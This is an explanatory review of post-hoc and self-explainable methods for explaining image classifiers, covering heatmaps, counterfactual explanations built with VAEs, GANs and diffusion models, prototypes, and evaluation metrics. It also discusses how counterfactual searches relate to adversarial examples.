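# Post-hoc and self-explainable methods for explaining image classifiers

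## What it means to explain an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "dog", and usually attaches a confidence to its answer. Most current ones are deep neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Explaining such a classifier means giving a person a true and understandable account of what in the image led to the answer. High accuracy does not provide that account, because a classifier can score well for bad reasons. In the *Introduction* to a textbook on interpretable machine learning, Molnar describes one classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background and another that used text present by chance on the images, and neither flaw lowered the score on the test set.

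Suppose a network labels a photograph of a face "smiling" with 95% confidence, and someone asks why. One possible answer is a heatmap, also called a saliency or attribution map, which colours the regions of the photograph that most influenced the score. For a smile, the colour would probably cover the mouth, and most people would find that convincing.

A heatmap can look right and still leave out much of what drives a classifier's score. It marks a region of the image but does not show what about that region would have to change to alter the score. In *Explainability Requires Interactivity*, Kirchler, Graf and colleagues (2021) ran four heatmap methods on a smile classifier, and on all five of their photographs the colour gathered mainly around the mouth. They then edited the photographs. In two of them, closing an open mouth barely lowered the classifier's confidence. In another, moderate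 makeup moved the classifier from undecided to a confident "smiling" with no noticeable change of expression, while darker skin and hair moved the same face to a confident "not smiling". The edits were not perfectly clean (the darker version also had slightly larger eyes), and five photographs are too few to tell how often this happens.

A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input image, as close to it as possible, that the classifier assigns to a different chosen class or confidence. For a photograph that a network labels "smiling", it would show the same person, light and background, with just enough changed for the network to label it "not smiling". The viewer compares the two photographs and sees which change mattered. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) looked through such pairs for a smile classifier and suspected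 that it used high cheekbones and red cheeks as signs of a smile. They tested this in the real world. The classifier labelled a non-smiling person with high cheekbones "smiling", and red makeup on the cheeks raised its confidence.

The network's owner could also compare the photograph with a typical smiling face and a typical unsmiling one, and report that it is closer to the smiling face. A prototype is a learned typical example, like these faces, of a class or part of a class. Because the same prototypes apply to every photograph, they reveal something about the classifier in general. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, built a smile classifier with visible prototypes and found that the prototypes looked female, a sign of possible bias that no single photograph would have revealed.

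### How the classifier computes its answer

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, write out the usual structure. An encoder F, which contains nearly all the layers of the network, turns the image x into a feature vector z = F(x), a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A linear last layer then computes one score per class. It multiplies each number in z by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

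score(c) = w_c · z + b_c

The softmax function turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. With two classes, the confidences depend only on the difference d between the scores, and the confidence in "smiling" is 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). A confidence of 95% corresponds to d = ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94, and at d = 0 both classes have a confidence of 50%. The points where two classes have equal scores form the decision boundary, and a counterfactual for the smiling face must lie on the other side of it. This boundary is flat in the space of feature vectors, because d is a weighted sum of the entries of z, but it can have almost any shape in the space of images.

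The last layer is simple enough to check by hand, but the layers before it make the network a black box. Nobody chose what the entries of z stand for, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human can follow, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*. The network would remain a black box even if its owner published every weight, because readers would not find the reason for "smiling" among them.

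Researchers deal with this in two ways. Post-hoc explanations, such as heatmaps and most counterfactuals, come from a separate method applied to a trained classifier, which stays unchanged. In a self-explainable model, the explanation is part of the computation that produces the prediction. It may be a set of prototypes or a concept bottleneck, which is a layer that predicts human-named attributes, such as "mouth open", from which alone the model is supposed to compute the class. Molnar warns that the line between the two approaches is blurred, since even the coefficients of a simple statistical model need some processing before people can interpret them. Self-explainable image classifiers also normally contain a deep encoder, so the features compared with a prototype may be hard to understand even if the comparison itself is easy to follow.

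### Generative models

The most direct way to make a counterfactual would be to adjust the photograph's pixels until the label changes. With an ordinary network, this usually produces an adversarial example, an image altered so slightly that the classifier errs but a viewer sees no meaningful change and learns nothing. Most counterfactual methods therefore change the image through a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in a dataset. Many of these models have a latent space, a lower-dimensional space of numbers. An encoder maps images into this space, and a decoder rebuilds them from it. A step in the latent space tends to change something people can see, such as the curve of a mouth.

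In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder and the decoder learn together. For each image x the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent dimension, which describe a small cloud of possible codes instead of a single point. Training draws a code z from the cloud, lets the decoder rebuild the image from it, and minimises

reconstruction error + KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z|x) is the cloud and p(z) is a reference distribution, normally a bell curve centred on zero. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the cloud differs from the reference. This second term keeps the codes close together, so the points between them also decode into plausible images. To edit a photograph, one encodes it, shifts the code and decodes the result. Haselhoff and colleagues give each class its own reference distribution and use the centre of the "smiling" distribution as the prototype.

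A generative adversarial network (GAN) also has two parts, but they train against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an image, and the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The trained generator has a latent space, but nothing yet maps a given photograph into it. Kirchler and colleagues, who used a GAN called StyleGAN2, searched for the photograph's code by adjusting it step by step until the generated image differed little from the photograph. Using a separate code for every layer of the generator improves the reconstruction but makes editing harder. The method in *Neural Networks Decoded* (2024) avoids the search by including an encoder in the GAN.

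A GAN can also learn the edit itself. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, the generator produces a series of variations on a photograph that gradually shift the classifier's prediction from one class to the other. As *DISSECT* (2021) describes the training, the generator receives the photograph and a requested confidence, and the penalty grows as the classifier's confidence on the new image moves further from the request. Such a generator is an explainer function, meaning a rule that takes an image and a requested classifier output and returns the counterfactual.

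Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε,

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

where ᾱ_t shrinks as the step number t grows, so that later steps contain less image and more noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t. If it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it ends with a new image. To edit an existing photograph, one adds noise only part of the way and then removes it, which preserves the overall layout while the model redraws the fine detail. Jeanneret and colleagues go 5 steps out of 50 for small face images. A basic diffusion model has no compact latent space, since x_t contains as many numbers as the image itself. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, supply one by conditioning the model on the output of a separate, frozen encoder. They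 also describe a rapid shift in counterfactual research from VAEs and GANs towards diffusion and its relatives.

### Two common datasets

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each 28 by 28 pixels. It is appealing because anyone can judge the explanations. For example, a counterfactual that turns a 4 into a 9 should close the gap at the top and change nothing else.

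The smiling face comes from CelebA, a dataset from the Hong Kong laboratory MMLAB. The laboratory's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, lists 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. Each photograph is labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes and the positions of five facial landmarks. UCF's *CelebA* page gives the image size as 178 by 218 pixels. CelebA-HQ is a sharper selection of 30,000 faces.

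The photos show celebrities, often at public events, and Kirchler and colleagues suspect that women at such events smile more and wear more makeup than celebrities do elsewhere. If so, makeup and smiling would be correlated, and a classifier could learn to treat makeup as evidence of a smile. The 40 attributes also omit hair length, which *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports as a limitation in explaining a gender classifier.

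### Criteria and how researchers measure them

A counterfactual is valid if the classifier being explained assigns it a different class from the original image. The flip rate is the share of attempts that produce a valid counterfactual, which *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) writes as N_flipped / N_total. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) checks with an external classifier, so its flip rate measures whether the wanted attribute appeared in the image rather than whether the explained classifier changed its prediction.

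Consistency is stricter and measures how closely the confidence reached on the counterfactual matches the confidence requested. Haselhoff and colleagues request every value from 5% to 95% in five-point steps for each image, run the resulting counterfactuals through the classifier, and correlate the requested values with the reached ones. Correlation can be high even when the match is poor. It would be 1 if the confidence reached were always half the confidence requested, so it is useful to report the squared error between the two as well.

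Proximity is how little the counterfactual differs from the original image. The simplest measures average the absolute (L1) or squared difference between corresponding pixels. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained network and compares the activations, which agrees better with human judgements of similarity. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses LPIPS to measure closeness, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues count it as a measure of sparsity, meaning that few features change.

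A low distance alone does not make a counterfactual good, because an unchanged photograph scores zero. In the MNIST comparison by Chowdhury and colleagues, an older method called REVISE had the smallest L1 distance, but only 2% of its images reached the target class. *Counter-DECEIVR* (2026) therefore treats intermediate distances as best. Bender and colleagues drop distance scores. They argue that many faint changes spread over an image score well even though the user learns nothing from them, while a readable counterfactual makes one clear change.

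Realism is how far the counterfactual looks like an image from the data. The standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a pretrained network and summarises each set of feature vectors by its mean μ and covariance Σ. It then computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

A lower FID is better, and the score describes a whole set of images, not a single one. It is biased for counterfactuals because most of their pixels are copied from the original images. Jeanneret and colleagues corrected for this by comparing the counterfactuals of one part of the dataset with the real images of the other part. On age in CelebA-HQ, one version of their method scored 16.4 before the correction, against 18.7 for an earlier method, DiME. After the correction, DiME was slightly ahead, with 27.8 against 28.2. They call the corrected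 score sFID. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* uses the same abbreviation for a different, sliding-window version, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

Transparency means that the explanation is an inspectable part of a simple prediction rule and can be shown as an image. It has no standard score, and one establishes it by examining how the model computes its prediction.

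Faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computed, is the hardest to measure. For example, a generator might add makeup whenever it adds a smile because the two occur together in its training data. Its counterfactuals could flip the label, look real and stay close to the original without showing which of the two changes the classifier responded to. The available tests mostly catch a cruder failure, in which the counterfactual is really an adversarial example. Chowdhury and colleagues blur the counterfactual slightly and check whether the new label remains. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* uses the non-adversarial rate, the share of successful flips that also flip a second, separately trained classifier. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern that misleads every classifier trained on the same data would pass this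 test. The test may also reject a counterfactual that correctly exposes a quirk of the first classifier alone.

Researchers disagree about where the explanation should come from. Some explain a trained classifier without changing it, which preserves its accuracy and works for networks already in use. Others build prototypes or concepts into the classifier, so that it uses them to make its predictions. Haselhoff and colleagues combine the two approaches in a generative classifier. It uses one latent space both to predict a label, such as "smiling", and to generate, through the decoder, the photograph that would have received the other label.

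## Explaining a trained classifier: searching for the smallest change that alters its decision

Much of the case for explaining a classifier after training comes from work on loans and data protection law, not on images. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that when a bank's computer turns down an applicant, the bank should say what would have changed the outcome, for example an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. The applicant can then understand the refusal, contest it if the recorded income is wrong, and know what to change before applying again, all without knowing how the bank's model works.

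They saw this as an advantage. Large networks chain more than a thousand functions and have over ten million parameters, while human working memory holds about seven items. They therefore doubted that anyone could explain the logic of such a network to a layperson, and laws requiring such an explanation might rule out many standard methods. Counterfactuals, they wrote, "bypass the substantial challenge of explaining the internal workings". The owner can use the most accurate model available without revealing trade secrets, and an auditor can examine a model already in use.

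Wachter and colleagues ran such an audit on a small network they had trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they computed a counterfactual, a changed version of the student's inputs that would receive an average prediction. The counterfactuals for both black students included a change of race, while those for the three white students did not. The network's predictions therefore depended on race. They pointed out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies. They expected large-scale statistics to be better at uncovering systematic bias.

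The person who receives the explanation does not need to look inside the model, but the person who produces it may need to. Wachter and colleagues used a search that follows gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each input. Computing gradients normally requires the model's weights, so an outside auditor who can only submit photographs and see the resulting confidences needs a different search.

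### The objective

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its outputs match the labels. A counterfactual search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. For an image x and a requested output y′, Wachter and colleagues look for the altered image x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + dist(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the classifier's output for the altered image. The squared difference is the prediction loss, which is zero when the output matches the requested value. If the classifier labels a photograph "smiling" with 95% confidence and the requested confidence is 50%, this loss starts at 0.45², or about 0.2. The search starts at or near the original image, so the distance is initially zero or close to it and grows as the image changes.

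The number λ sets the weight of the gap between the classifier's output and the requested output, relative to the distance from the original photograph. With a small λ, the best solution is the original or something very close to it, and the label stays the same. The search therefore solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to the request. As λ grows, the penalty for any remaining gap grows without limit, so the result is the closest image that meets the request. Some papers put λ on the distance instead, and a large λ then keeps the image closer to the original. Recent work on images, such as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, still uses the same two-part objective.

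The choice of distance can change the answer completely. One of the law students had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, and the network predicted an above-average result. With an ordinary squared distance, the search reached an average prediction by lowering the grade average to −1.6, which is impossible. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a drastic change in them counted as a short distance. Wachter and colleagues then divided the change in each feature by the amount that feature typically varies:

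dist(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

MAD_k is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a student's value and the median. The search now left the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the exam score to 32.4. Summing absolute rather than squared differences also favours solutions that change few features, which are easier to put into a sentence.

### How the search ends in an adversarial example

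Now let x be the photograph of the smiling face and let the search change its pixels. A CelebA photograph of 178 by 218 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 116,412 numbers, each on a scale of 256 levels. At 95% confidence the difference d between the scores for "smiling" and "not smiling" is 2.94, and it must fall to zero. For small changes, d behaves almost like a weighted sum:

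d(x + δ) ≈ d(x) + g · δ

The list δ contains the change to each number, and the gradient g contains the rate at which d changes with each number. To lower d, the search decreases every number whose gradient is positive and increases every number whose gradient is negative. If it changes them all by the same amount η, d falls by η times the sum of the absolute gradients.

That sum can be large even when every gradient is tiny. Suppose that moving a single number by one level shifts d by 0.00003 on average. Moving all 116,412 numbers by one level then lowers d by about 3.5, and the confidence in "smiling" drops from 95% to 37%. The label changes even though the person in the photograph is still smiling and nobody can see a difference of one level in 256.

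Closing the mouth would also change the label, but it might require changing 3,000 numbers by 50 levels each. The sum of squared differences from the original would then be 7,500,000, compared with only 116,412 for the invisible noise, so minimising this sum selects the noise. A better optimiser would only find the noise more reliably. Summing absolute differences makes the two totals much closer (150,000 against 116,412), but it also favours changing only the few numbers with the largest gradients, which leads to attacks on a handful of pixels.

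The fast gradient sign method is a well-known attack that changes every number in the input by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Near-linearity is only one proposed reason why it works. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) gives a more geometric one. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, there are few classes, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with another label is therefore probably in a region where the classifier had no training examples and its answers are unreliable.

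Wachter and colleagues argued for explaining decisions without opening the black box, but they made an exception for images. They warned that a counterfactual must come from a possible world as well as be close to the original, and that further research was needed before counterfactuals could serve as reliable explanations for images.

One could instead train the classifier to resist adversarial changes, which makes its counterfactuals more meaningful. But *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* notes that such classifiers are often significantly less accurate. Retraining also gives up the main advantage of post-hoc explanation.

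### Whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ in kind

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They thought the two differed because attackers choose distance measures that spread small changes over many variables, and because the resulting images could not exist in the real world. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel, and this change is visible and as sparse as possible, yet it explains nothing. Some adversarial images also still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a poor camera, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are formally the same, and that the difference lies in what the input numbers mean, since the brightness of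 one pixel means nothing to people, unlike a loan applicant's income.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, support the equivalence with mathematics. Suppose that the score near x is linear, with weights w, and falls short of the target score by m. With squared distance and λ now on the distance, the best change is

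δ = m · w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

As λ shrinks towards zero, this approaches m · w / ‖w‖², the shortest step that reaches the target. The DeepFool attack takes the same step when the target is the decision boundary.

They also compared the methods on tables of data about income, bail and credit. For each person, they ranked the features by how a counterfactual method had changed them and by how an attack had, then correlated the two rankings. Average correlations were between 0.90 and 1.00 for methods of the same type, such as two that follow gradients, and between 0.63 and 0.86 for methods of different types. These experiments did not use images. The linear analysis is valid only very close to the original input, but adversarial changes to a photograph also stay close to the original.

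Freiesleben nevertheless argues that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ by definition. In Freiesleben's definitions, a counterfactual is the closest input with a different output, whatever its true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified and lie near the original, but it need not be the closest such input. A digit classifier that never makes a mistake therefore has no adversarial examples, but one can still search for the smallest change that turns its decision from 3 to 9 and find a genuine 9.

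The definitions also give reason to doubt that meaningful inputs distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. A loan applicant who obtains credit by falsely reporting two more pets has attacked the model, even though "number of pets" is easy to understand. Freiesleben adds that attackers of models for tabular data have developed separate methods that look for features experts consider irrelevant. They would have had no reason to do so if ordinary counterfactual methods were sufficient.

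Pawelczyk and colleagues mainly compare what algorithms return, while Freiesleben mainly compares how the terms should be defined. The smiling face with invisible noise satisfies both of Freiesleben's definitions if it is the closest image with another label. Calling it adversarial is correct but does not help the search avoid it, because the search has no access to the true label. The search would need another way to favour images in which the smile itself disappears.

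Freiesleben cites work that traces adversarial examples to patterns that predict the class in the training data but that people do not use. If this is right, the adversarial noise reveals something true about the classifier, and a method that permits only natural-looking changes will leave it out.

### Swapping regions with an image of the other class

One way to keep noise out is to take every change from a real photograph. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, pair the image x with an image u that the classifier already assigns to the target class. They run both through the network's convolutional layers, which turn each image into a grid of cells. On their bird photographs the grid has 7 by 7 cells, and 512 numbers describe each cell. The method then copies cells from one grid into the other:

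φ(x′) = (1 − a) ∘ φ(x) + a ∘ P φ(u)

Here φ(x) is the grid for x, the matrix P rearranges the cells of u, and a contains a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep. The method aims to change the class by replacing as few cells as possible. Testing every combination would take far too long, so it replaces one cell at a time. It tries all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, keeps the replacement that most raises the probability of the target class, and repeats until the class changes.

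The method requires no further training. On MNIST, it needed 2.67 swaps on average. On the 200-species bird dataset, it needed 7.4 to change the decision to a random species and 5.3 to change it to a similar one. The choice of target photograph u mattered little, since the method chose the same first cell 78% of the time when given different photographs of the same species.

The swapped cells lay on the bird 97% of the time but covered the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In another, it correctly identified that the neck's colour had to change, but the pasted patch did not fit because the two birds stood in different poses.

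A less obvious weakness is that the classifier might label the composite picture shown to the viewer differently from the altered grid. Goyal and colleagues make this picture by pasting the corresponding patch onto the photograph, but it is only an illustration. The class changes when the classifier's last layers process the altered grid.

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, allowed swaps only between matching parts and drew on several photographs of the target class at once. Their explanations were 27% more consistent in meaning than those of a competing method, and the search was about ten times faster. Researchers still pursue the approach. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) calls it attractive because existing datasets supply the photographs to copy from and because it suits tasks in which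 a small area decides the class. Chowdhury and colleagues object that it depends on a large and varied pool of photographs and often fails to find a solution. It also cannot show a change that no photograph in the pool contains, such as the same mouth slightly less curved.

### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

A generative model can supply changes that no existing photograph contains. The method REVISE, which Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, introduced mainly for financial decisions, keeps the two-part objective but searches over latent codes z:

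min over z:  ℓ( f(G(z)), y′ ) + λ · dist(x, G(z))

G is the decoder of a variational autoencoder and ℓ is the prediction loss. The method encodes the photograph, then takes small gradient steps through the latent space, decoding each new code and running the classifier on the result until the predicted class changes. It doesn't modify the classifier, but it needs the classifier's gradients and an autoencoder trained on similar data.

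The intermediate images can also be informative. *xGEMs* (2018) describes a search of the same kind, in which a handwritten 5 gradually changed into a 7. At one stage the classifier labelled the digit an 8, although it already looked like a 7 to a human, and the final image alone would not have shown this mistake.

Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on CelebA with two hair-colour classifiers, one of which they trained on a deliberately biased set where all black-haired people were men and all blond people were women. When the search changed the hair colour, the biased classifier's counterfactuals also changed features associated with gender, and a separate gender classifier changed its answer much more often for these than for the other classifier's counterfactuals. The test is well designed because the same autoencoder produced both sets of images. Any link the autoencoder itself made between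 blond hair and women would affect both sets, so the difference has to come from the classifiers.

In *Clarity* (2022), counterfactuals from REVISE were generally better and less noisy than those from pixel searches, though some still looked unrealistic. Autoencoders tend to blur images, so the reconstruction differs from the photograph even before any edit. A viewer who compares the counterfactual with the original will therefore see changes that have nothing to do with the classifier. Chowdhury and colleagues add that counterfactuals from a pretrained decoder can drift from the original image, which makes them harder to interpret.

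Counterfactual search in a latent space is still formally linked to adversarial examples. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a counterfactual method that searches an autoencoder's latent space with an attack that searches a GAN's latent space. If both use the same encoder and decoder and may change every feature, they solve the same problem of finding the smallest latent step that changes the class. A good decoder keeps pixel noise out of the image, but it does not guarantee that the visible change justifies a new label. On MNIST, a search might slightly thicken a stroke of a 4 and make the classifier answer 9, although any person would still read a 4.

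### Training a generator to reach a requested confidence

REVISE runs a new search for every photograph. Progressive Exaggeration, by Singla and colleagues, trains a GAN once for a given classifier and then produces each counterfactual in a single pass. Its generator G takes the photograph x and a requested confidence r. *DISSECT* lists the three requirements that G is trained to meet.

The images must look real to the discriminator, which also takes the request into account. The classifier's confidence must match the request, and the penalty for a mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL( r ‖ f(G(x, r)) ). If the request is 50% and the classifier reports 60%, this penalty is about 0.02, and at 95% it rises to 0.83. The third demand concerns the case in which the request equals the confidence that the photograph already has. The generator should then return the photograph unchanged,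 so training penalises

‖x − G(x, f(x))‖₁

If the classifier labels a face "smiling" with 95% confidence, requesting versions of it at 70%, 50% and 20% confidence should therefore gradually weaken whatever features the classifier uses to detect a smile.

The classifier stays unchanged, but the owner has to train a new generator and discriminator for each classifier, which is considerably more work than running a search. *DISSECT* points out that the method also finds only one way to change the answer. If a smile classifier responds to the mouth, cheeks and makeup, the series will change all three together or leave some out, so the viewer cannot separate their effects.

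### Learning directions in a generator that stays fixed

Training a GAN takes a lot of compute, and good trained ones already exist. An approach that needs less compute leaves both the classifier and the generator unchanged and learns only how to move between latent codes.

GANalyze learns a single direction θ. Its authors used it to study what makes photographs memorable, with a network that scores memorability in place of the classifier. For a random code z and a step size t, training minimises

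( s(G(z + tθ)) − s(G(z)) − t )²

where s is the score. A step of size t along θ should therefore raise the score by t. The only thing that training adjusts is θ, and the same direction then applies to every image. This makes it easy to see what the score rewards in general, but a single direction fits poorly when different images would change class for different reasons. Learning from random codes also leaves open how to find the code of a particular photograph.

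C3LT, by Khorram and Fuxin, learns functions that move latent codes between classes, instead of moving the codes along a straight line. One function moves codes from class A to class B, and another moves them back. Training requires that the classifier assign the new class, that the image stay close to the original, and that a round trip through both functions end where it began. The round-trip requirement makes the functions less likely to discard details such as the background. The method still needs an encoder to explain a given photograph, and Chowdhury and colleagues warn that an encoder trained separately from the classifier may introduce its own bias.

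Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, train a small network that predicts a suitable step for each code and each attribute. The generator and the classifier can be trained on different datasets. Alipour and colleagues use the edited faces to compute two probabilities for a classifier of attractiveness. The necessity of an attribute is the probability that removing it would reverse a positive answer for faces that have it. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding it would reverse a negative answer for faces that lack it. Because these probabilities summarise thousands of counterfactuals, they are closer to the large-scale statistics that Wachter and colleagues recommended for detecting bias.

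The accuracy of the figures depends on the quality of the edits. Alipour and colleagues observed that editing one attribute also changed others, which they consider realistic because attributes also occur together in real faces. This is a drawback for an explanation, because the calculation includes the effects of the other attributes in the effect of the intended one.

### StylEx and the classifier's place in training

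A generator trained without the classifier may be unable to show what the classifier responds to. *Explaining in Style* (2021) gives the example of retinal scans. A GAN trained on these scans learns to produce convincing images, but it may not reproduce the small signs of a particular disease. In that case, searching its latent space could not reveal that a classifier relies on those signs.

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, had already let a fixed classifier shape the latent space of a variational autoencoder. They divide the latent code into factors α, which should influence the classifier's output Y, and factors β, which cover everything else needed to draw the image. Training maximises

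I(α; Y) + λ · D

The mutual information I(α; Y) measures how much α reveals about the output, and D measures how well the generated images match the data. The user has to choose λ and the number of factors. If λ is too small, the factors produce images unlike any in the dataset, and if it is too large, they barely affect the classifier.

StylEx, the method of *Explaining in Style*, applies the idea to StyleGAN, a GAN that produces detailed faces. StyleGAN first converts its latent vector into a longer list of style coordinates, which control the features that each layer draws. Shifting one coordinate often changes one visible attribute and little else. StylEx trains an encoder, a generator and a discriminator together while the classifier stays fixed, and it involves the classifier in two ways. The generator receives the classifier output that the new image should have. Training also compares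 the classifier's output C on the original x with its output on the reconstruction x′ and penalises the difference:

KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) )

If the reconstruction of a diseased retina lacks the signs of disease, the classifier's output changes and the penalty rises. The generator therefore has to preserve the features the classifier uses, even when they cover only a few pixels.

After training, StylEx shifts one style coordinate at a time, decodes the image and records the change in the classifier's output. It then ranks the coordinates by their average effect over many images. Viewers can examine the top few separately. One might open the mouth and another raise the cheekbones, changes that Progressive Exaggeration would merge into a single series. StylEx does not name the attributes, so people have to judge from the images what has changed, and a coordinate that alters two things at once can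 mislead them.

An experiment in *GANMEX* (2020) supports involving the classifier. The method uses a GAN to generate counterfactual images as reference points for heatmaps. In the experiment, the GAN was trained with its own class discriminator instead of the classifier being explained, and its images looked similar to those of the full method. The classifier's weights were then replaced with random numbers, layer by layer. This should make an explanation of the classifier deteriorate, but the counterfactuals and heatmaps stayed the same. They therefore reflected the difference between the classes in the data and nothing specific to the classifier.

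Involving the classifier in training carries the opposite risk, that the generator will produce adversarial examples. Chowdhury and colleagues first trained such a generator with the usual penalty on the pixel distance between the original and the counterfactual. It learned to return an image that looked like the original, with faint noise that made the classifier choose the target class, even though a discriminator was checking its images for realism. They then replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to the distances between their feature vectors.

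StylEx and Progressive Exaggeration both require a new GAN for every classifier, and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* describes GAN training as often unstable. Autoencoders are easier to train but tend to produce blurry images. Most newer work therefore edits the photograph with a diffusion model.

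## Diffusion models as editors of images for a fixed classifier

A diffusion model trained on faces can redraw the details of a photograph, and its training does not need to refer to smiles. To explain a smile classifier, one steers the model's denoising so that the classifier's prediction changes. The classifier stays fixed, and the same diffusion model can work with any face classifier. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) were the first to explain a classifier this way, with the method DiME in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, and most later post-hoc methods have followed their procedure.

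### Steering the removal of noise

DiME divides the path from photograph to pure noise into 200 steps and adds noise only up to step 60. The denoising network then works back from step 60 to step 0. At each step it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image, and the method draws that image from a bell curve whose mean it has shifted:

x_{t−1} ~ N( μ(x_t) − Σ(x_t) · ∇L, Σ(x_t) )

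Without ∇L this would be ordinary denoising. L is the two-part objective of the earlier searches, applied to a clean version x̂ of the noisy image x_t:

L = λ_c · ℓ( f(x̂), y′ ) + λ_d · dist(x, x̂)

Subtracting the gradient ∇L moves the image towards both the target class and the original image. The denoising network pushes the image towards plausible faces, which is supposed to prevent the adversarial noise that a search over pixels produces.

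Applying the classifier directly to x_t would be simpler but gives unreliable gradients, because the classifier was trained on clean photographs and a half-noisy face is unlike any of them. Earlier work on guided diffusion trained a separate classifier on noisy images, but a counterfactual made that way would explain that classifier instead of the one in use.

Jeanneret and colleagues measured how much the source of guidance matters on a small set of CelebA faces. Unguided denoising changed the classifier's answer for 8.6% of the faces, and guidance from the noisy images raised this only to 19.7%. Using the gradient at the original photograph for every step, which avoids the noise but ignores the changes already made, raised it to 70.0%. DiME, which uses a fresh clean image at every step, reached 97.9%.

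### Ways to obtain a clean image

At each guided step, DiME makes its clean image by running all the remaining denoising steps without guidance. This takes 60 network calls at step 60, 59 at the next step and so on, for a total of 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 calls per counterfactual. Computing the exact gradient through this chain would need too much memory, so DiME takes the gradient at x̂ and divides it by √(ᾱ_t). If the classifier's prediction has not changed by the end, DiME raises λ_c from 8 to 10, then to 15, and starts again each time.

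On CelebA, with a DenseNet-121 smile classifier, DiME changed 97.6% of the classifier's answers and had an FID of 3.17. DiVE, an earlier method, changed only 44.6% and had an FID of 29.4. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran DiVE for longer, it changed 92.0%, but its FID rose to 36.8. They attribute the gap to the older methods' compact latent codes, which discard unusual details that a lightly noised photograph retains. DiME still distorts some unrelated objects, such as pendants and hands.

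A much cheaper clean image comes from solving the noise formula for x₀ and inserting the network's noise prediction ε_θ, a step known as Tweedie's formula:

x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t) ) / √(ᾱ_t)

This takes one network call. The result approximates the average of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, so it is blurry when there is a lot of noise.

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used this estimate in their method DVCE to explain classifiers of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that guidance from an ordinary classifier still produced tiny changes similar to adversarial examples, because its gradients are noisy even on clean images. DVCE therefore adds a second, robust classifier, trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose gradients are more meaningful. In a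 step called cone projection, DVCE follows the robust classifier's gradient if it lies within an angle α of the explained classifier's gradient, and otherwise follows the closest direction that does. For any α below 90°, a small enough step in the resulting direction still raises the explained classifier's confidence in the target class.

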